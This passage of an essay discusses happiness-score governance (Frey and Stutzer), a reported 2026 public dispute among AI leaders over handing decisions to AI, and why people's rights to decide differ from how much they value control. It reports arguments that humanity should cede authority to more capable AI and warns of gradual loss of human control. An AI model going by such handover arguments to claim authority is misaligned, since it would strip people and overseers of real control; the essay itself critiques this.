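It would be wrong to forbid every such change. Someone who lets an AI plan her journeys for a year and finds that it plans them well has a good reason to care less about planning them herself. But her contentment would look the same if the AI had worn down her confidence, which is the familiar problem of adaptive preferences. As one safeguard, someone other than the AI's operator could periodically run the test suggested for James on a random sample of people.

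### Governing by happiness scores

Frey and Stutzer rely on happiness scores in their Swiss research, but they oppose maximizing them. *Maximising Happiness?* (Frey and Stutzer 1999) gives two main reasons. One is Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's rankings into a ranking for society can meet a few reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. This is the weaker reason, because the proof assumes that we can't compare one person's well-being with another's. Anyone who adds up happiness scores has already assumed that we can.

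Frey and Stutzer's other reason is that governments have no incentive to carry out the best policy, even if somebody calculates it. Economists who recommend maximizing happiness assume a benevolent dictator. Even if a welfare-maximizing AI were such a dictator, the objection would still apply to whoever builds it, decides how it measures welfare and can switch it off. Frey and Stutzer would rather choose good institutions, such as referendums and local self-government, and let people work out the results for themselves.

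Frey and Stutzer (2017) argue in *Public Choice and Happiness* that happiness research has clear limits if it reduces the interaction between citizens and government to monitoring reported happiness. A government can't tell from someone's life satisfaction score of 7 whether she wants a new hospital. Reporting that score also gives her no way to refuse the plan, whereas she could vote against it even if she were content with her life.

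### The 2026 dispute among AI companies

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will and often should hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. They argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to give it authority becomes irrational, or even unethical. They compare giving AI authority to giving up driving when self-driving cars are safer.

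Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that people would really want to "turn it over" to AI when lives or safety were at stake. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

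Leaders of rival companies took the other side, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern but thinks that letting it carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is clearly desirable in many cases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

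Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Axios stood by its story and that Amodei pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic.

Castro observes that the positions may be closer than they sound. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful, but it doesn't settle which decisions people should keep, because many decisions involve both. An AI that sets bail completes a task each time and also exercises the power of the state. Amodei's rivals appeal to human agency, but in the statements Axios quotes, they don't specify which decisions people should keep either.

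People could also lose control while keeping the right to decide. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. A minister who approves a budget drafted by an AI without being able to follow it has a formal right to decide but no real control over the budget.

### What people value and what they are owed

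Amodei also wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. This is a claim about what people are owed, whereas experiments measure what people value.

The amount a person would pay to control a decision is not a reliable guide to whether they have a right to control it. A man who never votes might sell his right to vote for $20, but a government that quietly dropped him from the electoral roll would still wrong him. A father might pay $50,000 to decide whom his adult daughter marries, but she doesn't owe him that power, however much he would pay. An AI that only added up these amounts could take away the man's vote and let the father decide whom his daughter marries.

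So the size of the control premium doesn't measure how strong a claim people have to decide. Kate has a claim to decide about surgery on her own body, whether or not she enjoys deciding. A citizen has a claim to a vote because she has to live under the laws like everyone else, and because voters need to be able to remove whoever is in power.

What people value still matters, because an AI can respect the same right in many ways. Kate must be able to refuse surgery whatever the results of the experiments, but those results can help determine whether the AI should begin with a recommendation, a list of options or an offer to decide for her.
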